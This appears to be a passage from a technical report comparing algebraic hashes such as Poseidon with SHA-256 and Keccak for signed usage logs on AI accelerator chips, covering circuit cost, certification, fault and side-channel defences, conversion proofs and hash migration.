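The published standard-cell designs for Poseidon are also accelerators for provers. AcclMT, which builds Merkle trees with 256-bit Poseidon, takes up 20.87 square millimetres at 28 nanometres and runs at 500 MHz. Two hash engines fill nearly all of that area, and each computes up to 14 million hashes a second. Each engine has 30 modular multipliers, so one multiplier with its share of the surrounding logic takes up about a third of a square millimetre. That is three to five times the area of a whole Keccak core on Gürkaynak and colleagues' chip, even though their chip uses a much coarser 65-nanometre process.

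Ku and colleagues estimate that their accelerator for 64-bit Goldilocks would take 24.93 square millimetres and 12 watts at 16 nanometres. Its multiplier arrays take up 61% of that area and contain 2,304 units, or about 0.0066 square millimetres per unit. They list UniZK, an earlier Goldilocks accelerator, at 57.8 square millimetres and 96 watts at 7 nanometres. A single multiplier unit could run a Goldilocks log, so the area and power of these accelerators are not a good reason to reject Poseidon for logging.

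There seems to be no published standard-cell figure for a minimal MiMC, Rescue or Poseidon core, but the number of stored bits gives a rough lower limit on gate count. A MiMC-7 core needs three 254-bit registers in its multiplier and three more for the record, the previous digest and the current value. These hold 1,524 bits, about as many as Keccak stores, and take around 11,000 gates before any adders. Three-element Poseidon needs about nine such registers, or 16,000 gates, because it has to keep the old state while it multiplies by the matrix. The BabyBear version of Poseidon2 needs only about 840 bits, including a copy of the input for compression mode, so its storage would take around 6,000 gates.

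A compact algebraic hash is therefore probably about the size of a standard one, and a small-field version could be smaller than Keccak. These estimates leave out control logic and wiring, and real designs are often larger. AMZ-3 has 5,518 memory bits, which would take nearly 39,000 gates in standard cells.

### Firmware and borrowed multipliers

The chip may not need a dedicated circuit. A 32-bit processor core splits a 254-bit number into eight words, so one Montgomery multiplication takes 136 word products. The firmware column in the earlier table is based on ten cycles per product, including loading words and handling carries. Careful code would be faster and a core with a slow multiplier would be slower, but the estimated times are so far below a minute that the error hardly matters. BabyBear is fastest in firmware because each of its elements fits in one word.

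Many security chips also contain a large multiplier for public-key signatures. OpenTitan has a programmable big-number processor with 256-bit registers and a 64-bit multiplier. One 254-bit Montgomery multiplication uses that multiplier 36 times and takes perhaps 100 cycles, including the additions. At 100 MHz, Poseidon would take about 0.8 milliseconds per link, with no new hardware.

This works only if the firmware can choose the prime. Some signature engines are hard-wired for one elliptic curve and exploit the special form of its prime, which BN254's prime lacks. The large multiplier may also disappear from future chips. The weakness reported in elliptic curves in December 2026 gives manufacturers a strong reason to move to post-quantum signatures, and ML-DSA works modulo a 23-bit prime. A chip that supports only ML-DSA would not need a 256-bit multiplier but would still need Keccak.

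### Storing the constants

Algebraic hashes need more memory for constants than standard ones, mainly because each constant is a whole field element.

| Hash | Constants | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Keccak | 24, with 7 varying bits each | 21 bytes |
| SHA-256 | 64 round constants and 8 starting words | 288 bytes |
| Poseidon2, BabyBear, 16 elements | 141, and 16 matrix entries | 0.6 KB |
| Poseidon2, BN254, 3 elements | 81 | 2.6 KB |
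| MiMC-7 | 90 | 2.9 KB |
| Rescue-Prime, BN254, 3 elements | 84, and 9 matrix entries | 3 KB |
| Poseidon, BN254, 3 elements | 195, and 9 matrix entries | 6.5 KB |

A few kilobytes of read-only memory take little room on a chip, and the designer can use more memory to make the hash faster. Rearranging Poseidon's partial rounds cuts the matrix work in each round from nine multiplications to five, so a call takes about 600 multiplications instead of 828. But each partial round then needs its own sparse matrix, and storing these matrices takes about 9 KB more.

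An owner would gain little by altering the constants, because the digests would then fail the verifier's check. The greater danger is an accidental error, which would make an honest owner's log fail too. The chip should therefore keep a checksum of the constants, or hash a known input at start-up and compare the digest with the expected one.

### Checking and certifying the circuit

Engineers can use automated tools to prove that a circuit matches its specification for every possible input. These tools work well on the XORs, ANDs and rotations in SHA-256 and Keccak. They have long worked poorly on large multipliers, because the number of cases grows too quickly.

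A bit-serial multiplier is easier to check because it repeats one small step. In every row of the table for 46 × 46, the doubled number times the number formed by the unread bits, plus the running total, equals 96 modulo 101. After the fourth bit, for example, 29 × 2 + 38 = 96. The engineer only has to prove that a single step preserves this value, and the correctness of the whole multiplication follows by induction. Because the log doesn't need a fast circuit, the designer can choose one that is both smaller and easier to verify.

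Ordinary tests would miss some errors in these circuits. For example, a multiplier might subtract p when a sum is greater than p but not when it equals p, leaving p where the result should be 0. In a 254-bit field, a random test has almost no chance of producing that exact sum.

The standard hashes are easier to certify. FIPS 140-3, the main US standard for cryptographic modules, recognises SHA-2 and SHA-3, and NIST runs a testing programme for both. The standard does not recognise MiMC, Rescue or Poseidon. A certified chip may contain one of them, but the certificate does not cover that function's security. The parties to a treaty could organise their own evaluation, but they would have to agree on parameters, test inputs and a laboratory.

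### Faults and leaks

A chip's owner can attack it physically, with plenty of time and good equipment. In a fault attack, the attacker uses a laser pulse or a brief disturbance in the voltage or clock to cause errors in the circuit. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from the chip's power use, timing or radiation. Ganji, in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, warns that attackers can use laser faults to extract user data even when the AI hardware computes on encrypted data, and that side channels can still reveal a model's weights. She argues that the right cryptographic methods can stop such attacks, but with considerable overhead.

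An owner trying to falsify a log gains more from a fault just before the hash than from one inside it. If the owner makes the chip skip some rounds, the digest no longer matches the true record under the full hash, but the owner still cannot find a false record that does match. Suppose instead that the chip is about to log 30 operations, and the owner uses a laser to clear the bit worth 16. The chip then hashes and signs a record of 14 operations, and no proof will ever expose the change because the hash is correct and the signature is valid.

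The chip should therefore protect the path from the counter to the hash at least as carefully as the hash. It can keep two copies of each counter, one with its bits inverted, and compare them immediately before and after hashing. It should protect the stored digest in the same way, since an owner who could reset it to an earlier value could erase everything logged since. Hashing each record twice and comparing the results would catch most random errors, and there is enough time to do this even with Rescue-Prime. With Rescue-Prime, the chip can also do a quicker check by raising each fifth root back to the fifth power.

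Side channels matter less here than in encryption, because the owner is allowed to know the records. The secret numbers are an exception, because if the chip derives them from a hidden key, an owner who learned the key could predict them and again prepare pairs of colliding records. The signing key is an even more valuable target, whichever hash the log uses.

A bit-serial multiplier is particularly exposed here because in each cycle it adds either the other number or zero, so its power use can reveal one operand bit by bit. The usual defence is masking, in which the chip splits each secret into random shares and computes on them separately. Masking suits algebraic hashes well because the chip can split a field element into two shares that add up to it, then apply the matrix to each share separately. Only the multiplications need products across shares and fresh random numbers. Keccak is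 also fairly easy to mask because only its AND operations mix the shares. OpenTitan offers a masked version. SHA-256 is harder to mask because it alternates between XOR and ordinary addition, and each needs a different kind of share.

### When the hash has to change

Nobody can patch a fixed circuit after the chip has shipped, so a designer who builds in an algebraic hash should make it adjustable. A Poseidon circuit can read its constants, matrix and number of rounds from memory, much as AcclMT lets the user configure them. Adding rounds then only makes hashing slower, and one more partial round of three-element Poseidon needs 12 multiplications, or 0.03 milliseconds on the bit-serial circuit. A circuit with a programmable prime could also move from BN254 to a 31-bit field. Ku and colleagues calculate that a fixed 256-bit multiplier array uses only 6.25% of its capacity on 64-bit numbers,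 which would be a serious loss in a prover but doesn't matter for a log.

Firmware is more flexible, since an update can replace the whole hash function. But anyone who can install an update can also install a weak hash. So both the chip's owner and the verifier should have to approve each change, and the chip should block rollbacks to earlier versions.

When the chip switches to a new hash function, it can start a new chain by hashing the last old digest into the new header. But if someone later finds a way to forge inputs for the old hash, the owner could rewrite the earlier part of the log. While the old hash is still safe, the chip should read the old records back, check them against the old chain, hash them again with the new function and sign the result. A Keccak core at 100 MHz would hash a 90-day log in about 7 milliseconds if the records arrived fast enough, while firmware running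 Poseidon on every link would take about 24 minutes.

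## Deciding which hash runs on the chip and which in the proof

The chip's log and the later proofs can use different hashes. A designer can use an algebraic hash for both, a standard hash for both, or a standard hash on the chip, with the owner converting the finished log to an algebraic one.

### One hash for both jobs

Using an algebraic hash both on the chip and in the proof minimizes the work of proving. In a prime-field system, proving every link of one accelerator's 90-day log takes 64 million constraints with Poseidon and 6.9 billion with SHA-256, including range checks. The difference matters most when the owner has little computing power, when the verifier keeps asking questions about every record, or when each proof has to verify earlier proofs. But the chip's permanent evidence then depends on the newer hash function. If someone breaks Poseidon in ten years, the digests that the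 chip signed before then will no longer rule out a forged history.

Using a standard hash, such as SHA-256 or Keccak, both on the chip and in the proof requires the least new trust. Many chips already contain the circuit, a laboratory can certify it, and the owner can switch to a better prover later. The main drawback has been proving time. Binary-field provers have cut that to under a second for one accelerator's log, but the fastest of them do not yet hide the records.

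### Converting the log once

The mixed arrangement keeps the standard hash on the chip and adds a single large proof:

1. The chip chains its records with SHA-256 and signs the latest digest, D.
2. At the end of the period, the owner hashes the same records into a Merkle tree with Poseidon and obtains the root, R.
3. The owner proves that it knows a list of records that leads to D under SHA-256 and to R under Poseidon.
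4. The verifier checks this proof and the chip's signature on D, then stores R next to D.
5. Later proofs about those records start from R and contain no SHA-256.

The conversion is sound only if both hashes take the same records as input. SHA-256 needs each record as bits and Poseidon needs it as a field element, so the prover should supply the bits once and let the circuit compute the field element from them. A count of 30 then enters SHA-256 as 11110 and Poseidon as 16 + 8 + 4 + 2. If the circuit let the prover supply the count separately for each hash, the owner could give 30 to SHA-256 and 3 to Poseidon, and every later proof would be valid even though the total was false.

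Suppose that proving the whole log takes an amount of work S with the standard hash and A with the algebraic one. The conversion takes S + A, and n later proofs take nA. Without the conversion, they would take nS. The conversion therefore saves work once

n > (S + A) / (S − A)

For SHA-256 in a prime field, S is 6.88 billion constraints. A is about 95 million, which covers two Poseidon calls per record for the tree and the range checks the proof still needs. The right-hand side is 1.03, so the conversion saves work overall once there is a second proof. This would hold even if the standard hash took only four times as much work as the algebraic one.

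If the owner has a binary-field prover, they can use it to prove the standard hash directly, but a conversion to ordinary Poseidon involves prime-field arithmetic and has to run in a slower prime-field system. On standard hashes, the prime-field prover Plonky3 is 16 to 38 times slower than the binary-field prover BinarySpartan, so the break-even point rises to roughly 18 to 45 proofs.

Converting to Poseidon2b, the binary-field version of Poseidon2, would keep everything in one field. But *Poseidon2b is secure!*, a post by a Poseidon2b user on Ethereum's research forum, cites a Binius benchmark in which Keccak took 0.425 seconds to prove and Poseidon2b took 0.564, so on those figures converting would never save proving time.

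| What the owner would do without a conversion | When the conversion pays off |
|---|---|
| Prove every SHA-256 link each time, in a prime field | Second proof |
| Prove every Keccak link each time, with BinarySpartan | About the 18th to 45th proof |
| Prove every Keccak link each time in Binius, where the alternative is Poseidon2b | Never |
| Open two SHA-256 records that hold running totals | About the 72,000th proof |

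The last row assumes that the owner converts all 129,600 records but each later proof opens only two. Conversion is therefore almost useless for a log with running totals.

The mixed arrangement also limits the damage from a weakness in Poseidon. The verifier can discard R and ask for a new conversion under a different hash, because D still binds the owner to the original records. The owner must keep those records, and the verifier must treat every proof based on the old root as unreliable.

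### Keeping two chains in parallel

A chip can also run both hashes on every record and sign the two latest digests together. The verifier then gets a Poseidon digest from the chip and doesn't need a conversion proof. The second chain doesn't need new circuitry, because firmware can compute a Poseidon link in milliseconds.

Routine proofs would use the Poseidon chain. If researchers found a weakness in Poseidon, the verifier could demand a proof over the SHA-256 chain instead, and a forger who had broken only Poseidon would fail. This works only if the owner can still produce the second proof, so the parties should rehearse it. The two chains together are only about as strong as the stronger hash, because Antoine Joux showed in 2004 that an attacker can find many collisions in one chain and search among them for a collision in the other.

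Keeping parallel SHA-256 and Poseidon chains doesn't protect against a false counter or a stolen signing key, and it gives the owner another way to tamper with the log. A laser pulse between the two hash computations could lower a count after it has been hashed with SHA-256 but before it is hashed with Poseidon. The chip should compare the record with a stored copy before each hash. The verifier can also ask for proof that the closing record is the same in both chains, which takes about 53,000 constraints in a prime field.

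### Why Ethereum's researchers dropped Poseidon

Ethereum's researchers faced much the same choice. On 13 August 2026, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation announced that the Foundation would drop Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's base layer and use SHA or BLAKE, the family that includes BLAKE3. *Ethereum Drops Poseidon From Future Post-Quantum Design* (Le, 2026) reported that Drake described no break in Poseidon and asked no existing system to change. The Foundation changed its plans because provers had improved. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, Drake said that in hindsight the key was "hash-friendly SNARKs" rather than SNARK-friendly hashes.

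On 24 November, Ethereum Foundation researchers recommended Keccak-256 after comparing it with Poseidon, Poseidon2, BLAKE3, BLAKE2 and SHA-256 (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). They wanted the hash with the most public cryptanalysis and a security margin so wide that breaking it would take completely new methods. Ethereum also already uses Keccak-256. BLAKE3 was faster to prove, at about 2.2 million compressions a second on a machine with 16 virtual processors, but the researchers rejected it because it has only seven rounds and few people have analysed it. The Foundation's prover, LeanVM, can still prove more than 500,000 Keccak permutations a second.

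A usage log needs far less hashing than Ethereum, so if standard hashes are fast enough for Ethereum, they are fast enough for the log. Ivezic estimates that verifying hash-based signatures from Ethereum's roughly 900,000 validators would take about 374,000 hashes a second. Ten thousand accelerators that each write one record a minute produce 167 links a second, less than 1/2,000 of that rate.

Ethereum's developers have not yet adopted the planned change, and Ivezic gives 2027 as the target for a production version of LeanVM. He notes that Drake's August claim of a million hashes a second on a laptop relied partly on an automated AI project that had published no method.

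Rothblum had already argued against algebraic hashes on two grounds. First, they have had much less scrutiny than SHA-256 or Keccak, and attackers have repeatedly exploited their algebraic structure. Second, they depend on one field, so designers must choose between a hash that is fast in the prover and one that is fast everywhere else. A standard hash works the same way whether or not its computation is ever proved.

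The lock-in argument is stronger for a chip than for software, because a prime-field Poseidon circuit that has shipped gains nothing from the binary-field versions that Grassi and colleagues designed later. In CryptoSlate's *Ethereum considers Poseidon hash to boost zero-knowledge proof efficiency*, Ye Zhang, co-founder of the Ethereum scaling project Scroll, similarly objected that Poseidon's many configurations could limit the choice of proof system. Scroll had started with Poseidon but planned to return to Keccak for performance reasons.

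Six months before Drake's announcement, developers wanted Ethereum to add Poseidon as a precompile, a built-in function that all Ethereum node software must support. According to Ivezic, Vitalik Buterin resisted committing to one version because, if problems with Poseidon2 forced a change, Ethereum would have to keep supporting a function that nobody used. A dedicated circuit on a chip could likewise end up unused if the hash function had to change.

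### The case for Poseidon that remains

In March 2026, according to Peker's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of Efficiency Loss if Ethereum Drops Poseidon Hash*, Buterin called BLAKE a strong option but said that losing Poseidon's efficiency would be a real setback for combining signatures and proving the network's state quickly. He said this before the fastest binary-field provers appeared. In Cryptonewz's *ethereum missing key element poseidon hash in zkevm privacy push developer claims*, the developer Soleimani argued that Poseidon was already the "most battle-tested" hash in zero-knowledge systems and that leaving it out made private transactions too expensive. Poseidon may well be the most battle-tested algebraic hash, but SHA-256 and Keccak have had far more scrutiny.

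*Poseidon2b is secure!* gives the most specific defence, for a version its author runs with four 128-bit elements, eight full rounds and 58 partial rounds. Merz and Rodríguez García's round-skipping method applies to states of 12 to 24 elements, so it does not apply to this version. Another attack in their paper does, but by the post's calculation it would take around 2⁴¹⁰ operations. The post is right that nobody can judge Poseidon's security without fixing the parameters. But the calculation covers only published attacks, as the post acknowledges, and a narrow version that few people use may attract little new analysis.

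The same author chooses an algebraic hash for a practical reason. On that network, one computer proves each block and every node verifies the proof, so fast verification matters. In the Binius benchmark, verification took 6.52 milliseconds with Poseidon2b and 46.59 with Keccak. A critic in the discussion suggested that the circuits for the standard hashes might be poorly written, and the author conceded that the benchmark cannot distinguish the effect of the hash from the effect of its circuit's quality.

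Faster verification helps a usage log much less, because the log has few verifiers. A regulator who checks 10,000 proofs every 90 days would need about eight minutes each time with Keccak and about one minute with Poseidon2b.

### Poseidon for training data, SHA-256 for network taps

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes using both kinds of hash in a system that would let an AI developer prove that a training run followed a declared procedure. At every step of the run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays of intermediate numbers in each layer of the model and add them to a hash chain. These commitments use Poseidon. The auditor's network taps, which copy the traffic between servers, hash that traffic with SHA-256.

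The taps need SHA-256 because a large cluster's network carries several hundred gigabytes a second. Many SHA-256 circuits working side by side can hash data that fast, while commercial reconfigurable and network chips handle less than one gigabyte a second with Poseidon. Poseidon takes less work inside the proof, where Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 75 constraints for a Poseidon call and 7,500 for a SHA-256 compression. They calculate that using SHA-256 for the training commitments as well would multiply the work of checking Merkle paths by about 100 but save less than 1% of the GPUs' time.

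Their budget makes this argument look weaker than it is, because it seems to leave out hashing the numbers at the end of each Merkle path. The paths themselves account for only about 0.02% of the constraints, so a hundredfold increase would add just 2%. But a check may open a row of 16,384 two-byte numbers, which fills 512 SHA-256 blocks and takes 3.8 million constraints to hash. The multiplications that use the row take about 1.5 million. Hashing it with Poseidon would take roughly 150,000 if each call absorbed eight numbers.

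When a number also crosses the network, the proof opens it under both commitments and checks that the values agree. This check resembles the conversion of a log, but it covers only random samples. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing a change to 1% of the numbers is about 10⁻²⁰. Sampling would not be safe for converting a hash chain, because a single broken link is enough to attach a false history, and 4,605 samples from 129,600 links would include that link less than 4% of the time.

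The developer in this scheme computes Poseidon in GPU software and can later replace it with Poseidon2 or a similar hash, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Their choice of Poseidon is therefore weak support for building it into a chip. The scheme is also unbuilt, with 13 open problems and an estimated 36 months of work before a deployable proof of concept.

### Three example logs

For one device with a cumulative counter, a standard hash should be used both on the chip and in the proof. Every 90 days, the owner opens two records, which takes four SHA-256 compressions and at most about half a second on a laptop, even in a prime-field system. Poseidon would save no more than that half second.

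Proving every record from a fleet of 10,000 chips means covering 1.296 billion links. With Poseidon2, this would take about 28 minutes in Plonky3 on a desktop computer. BinarySpartan would take 1.3 hours with Keccak, and LeanVM's reported speed implies at most 43 minutes. If the owner needs zero knowledge now, Binius64 would take about 28 hours with SHA-256 on one machine, or under three hours on ten. An algebraic hash on the chip would save the owner about a day of one computer's time every 90 days, which is too little to justify building the newer function into 10,000 chips. The savings could be large enough if verifiers asked dozens of separate questions about every record, but the owner could then convert the log to an algebraic hash.

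The third log has a small verifier that accepts only prime-field proofs, perhaps because an inspector's device has fixed software. If the verifier needs only running totals, a standard hash throughout works. If there will be repeated queries about every record, the owner should keep Keccak on the chip and convert the log. For one accelerator, the conversion would take a little over a minute and 21 GB of memory on a desktop computer, and each later proof would take about a third of a second. An algebraic hash on the chip makes sense for this log only if the owner cannot run the conversion proof, or if the system must combine many proofs into one and cannot handle standard hashes while doing so.

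### Making the hash replaceable

Old cryptography tends to stay in use after the reason for it has gone. Ivezic gives the example of RC4, a cipher that websites used partly because the stronger AES was slow in software. Intel added AES instructions to its processors in 2010, but the internet's standards body did not ban RC4 from web encryption until February 2015. Ethereum could change course quickly because Poseidon was still only planned for its base layer, but chips in data centres would be much harder to change.

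Each signed digest should therefore carry an algorithm identifier, a short number that refers to one complete specification, including the field, constants and record format. The chip must sign this number together with the digest. Otherwise, an owner could claim that a strong hash's digest came from a weak one. For example, if a chip signed 73 as the output of a strong hash, the owner could present it as an output of the toy hash and offer the false records 12, 4 and 4. The verifier should also keep its own list of accepted identifiers, each with an expiry date, so that the owner cannot choose an outdated hash.

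A change of hash needs an overlap period in which the chip keeps both chains and signs both digests. Two reporting periods would be sensible, one to compare the new results with the old and one to correct any errors. The parties should agree beforehand which chain takes precedence if the two conflict. They should also set an expiry date for the old identifier, because otherwise some owner or verifier will always have a reason to delay.

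To protect old records, a working chip can hash them again with the new function, but many chips will have left service by then. For those chips, the owner can produce a conversion proof that links the old digest to a new root. With BinarySpartan, moving one accelerator's 90-day log from SHA-256 to Keccak would take about 1.1 seconds. The verifier has to date and sign the new root because the proof is convincing only if the owner made it while the old hash was still secure. The verifier's signature also preserves the evidence if the chip's signature scheme later fails.

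This re-anchoring has to happen before a practical attack exists. When the Ethereum Foundation warned in December 2026 that the cryptography behind Tornado Cash was weak, it could urge users to withdraw their funds, as Abrams reported, but owners cannot withdraw an old log. For SHA-1, a predecessor of SHA-256, twelve years passed between the first theoretical collision attack in 2005 and the first real collision in 2017. Newer hashes may leave much less time. Griffin and Anemoi faced full-round attacks within about two years of publication, and Ivezic estimates that AI models can now produce a publishable attack in a week for about $100,000.

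The parties could agree to act as soon as an attack breaks three quarters of a function's rounds in fewer than 2¹²⁸ operations. Attacks have reached 38 of 64 steps of SHA-256 and 5 of 24 rounds of SHA3-256. Root-finding attacks reach up to 48 of 65 rounds of 254-bit Poseidon, just below the threshold. The reported attack on 28 of 31 rounds of the 24-element KoalaBear version would already have required the parties to act.

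### Standards and rival states

NIST's standards for SHA-256 and SHA-3 give engineers a common reference for both chips and proof circuits. Axiom, for example, translated the constraints of production SHA-256 and Keccak circuits into the proof checker Lean and wrote reference specifications there from NIST's standards. BLAKE2 has a public specification from 2015, but it is only informational. Poseidon, Rescue and MiMC rely on their designers' papers and reference code, which leave more decisions to each developer. A standard padding rule would help prevent errors like the zero-padding collision described in GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Soroban-Poseidon package* (2026).

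A log that requires certification should use SHA3-256 instead of the Keccak-256 that Ethereum's researchers chose. The proving work is almost identical.

Rival states may not accept a function just because an American agency has approved it. Keccak, which came from a European team, is probably easier to agree on than SHA-256, which the US National Security Agency designed. Khovratovich calls the competition Keccak won the canonical example of earning trust through public scrutiny. NIST received 64 submissions, and published attacks eliminated dozens of them. Khovratovich hopes Poseidon will earn similar confidence from a long record of attacks by the best researchers. Until it does, a state's experts would have to judge a much younger function and make sure nobody had rigged its matrix.

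China and Russia have their own hash standards, SM3 and Streebog. The international standard ISO/IEC 10118-3 includes both, along with SHA-256 and SHA-3. SM3 closely resembles SHA-256 and should take a similar amount of work in a binary-field prover. If the US and China could not agree on one function, each chip could keep one chain with SHA-256 and another with SM3, and each proof could cover both. The owner would then have to break both hash functions to falsify the log.
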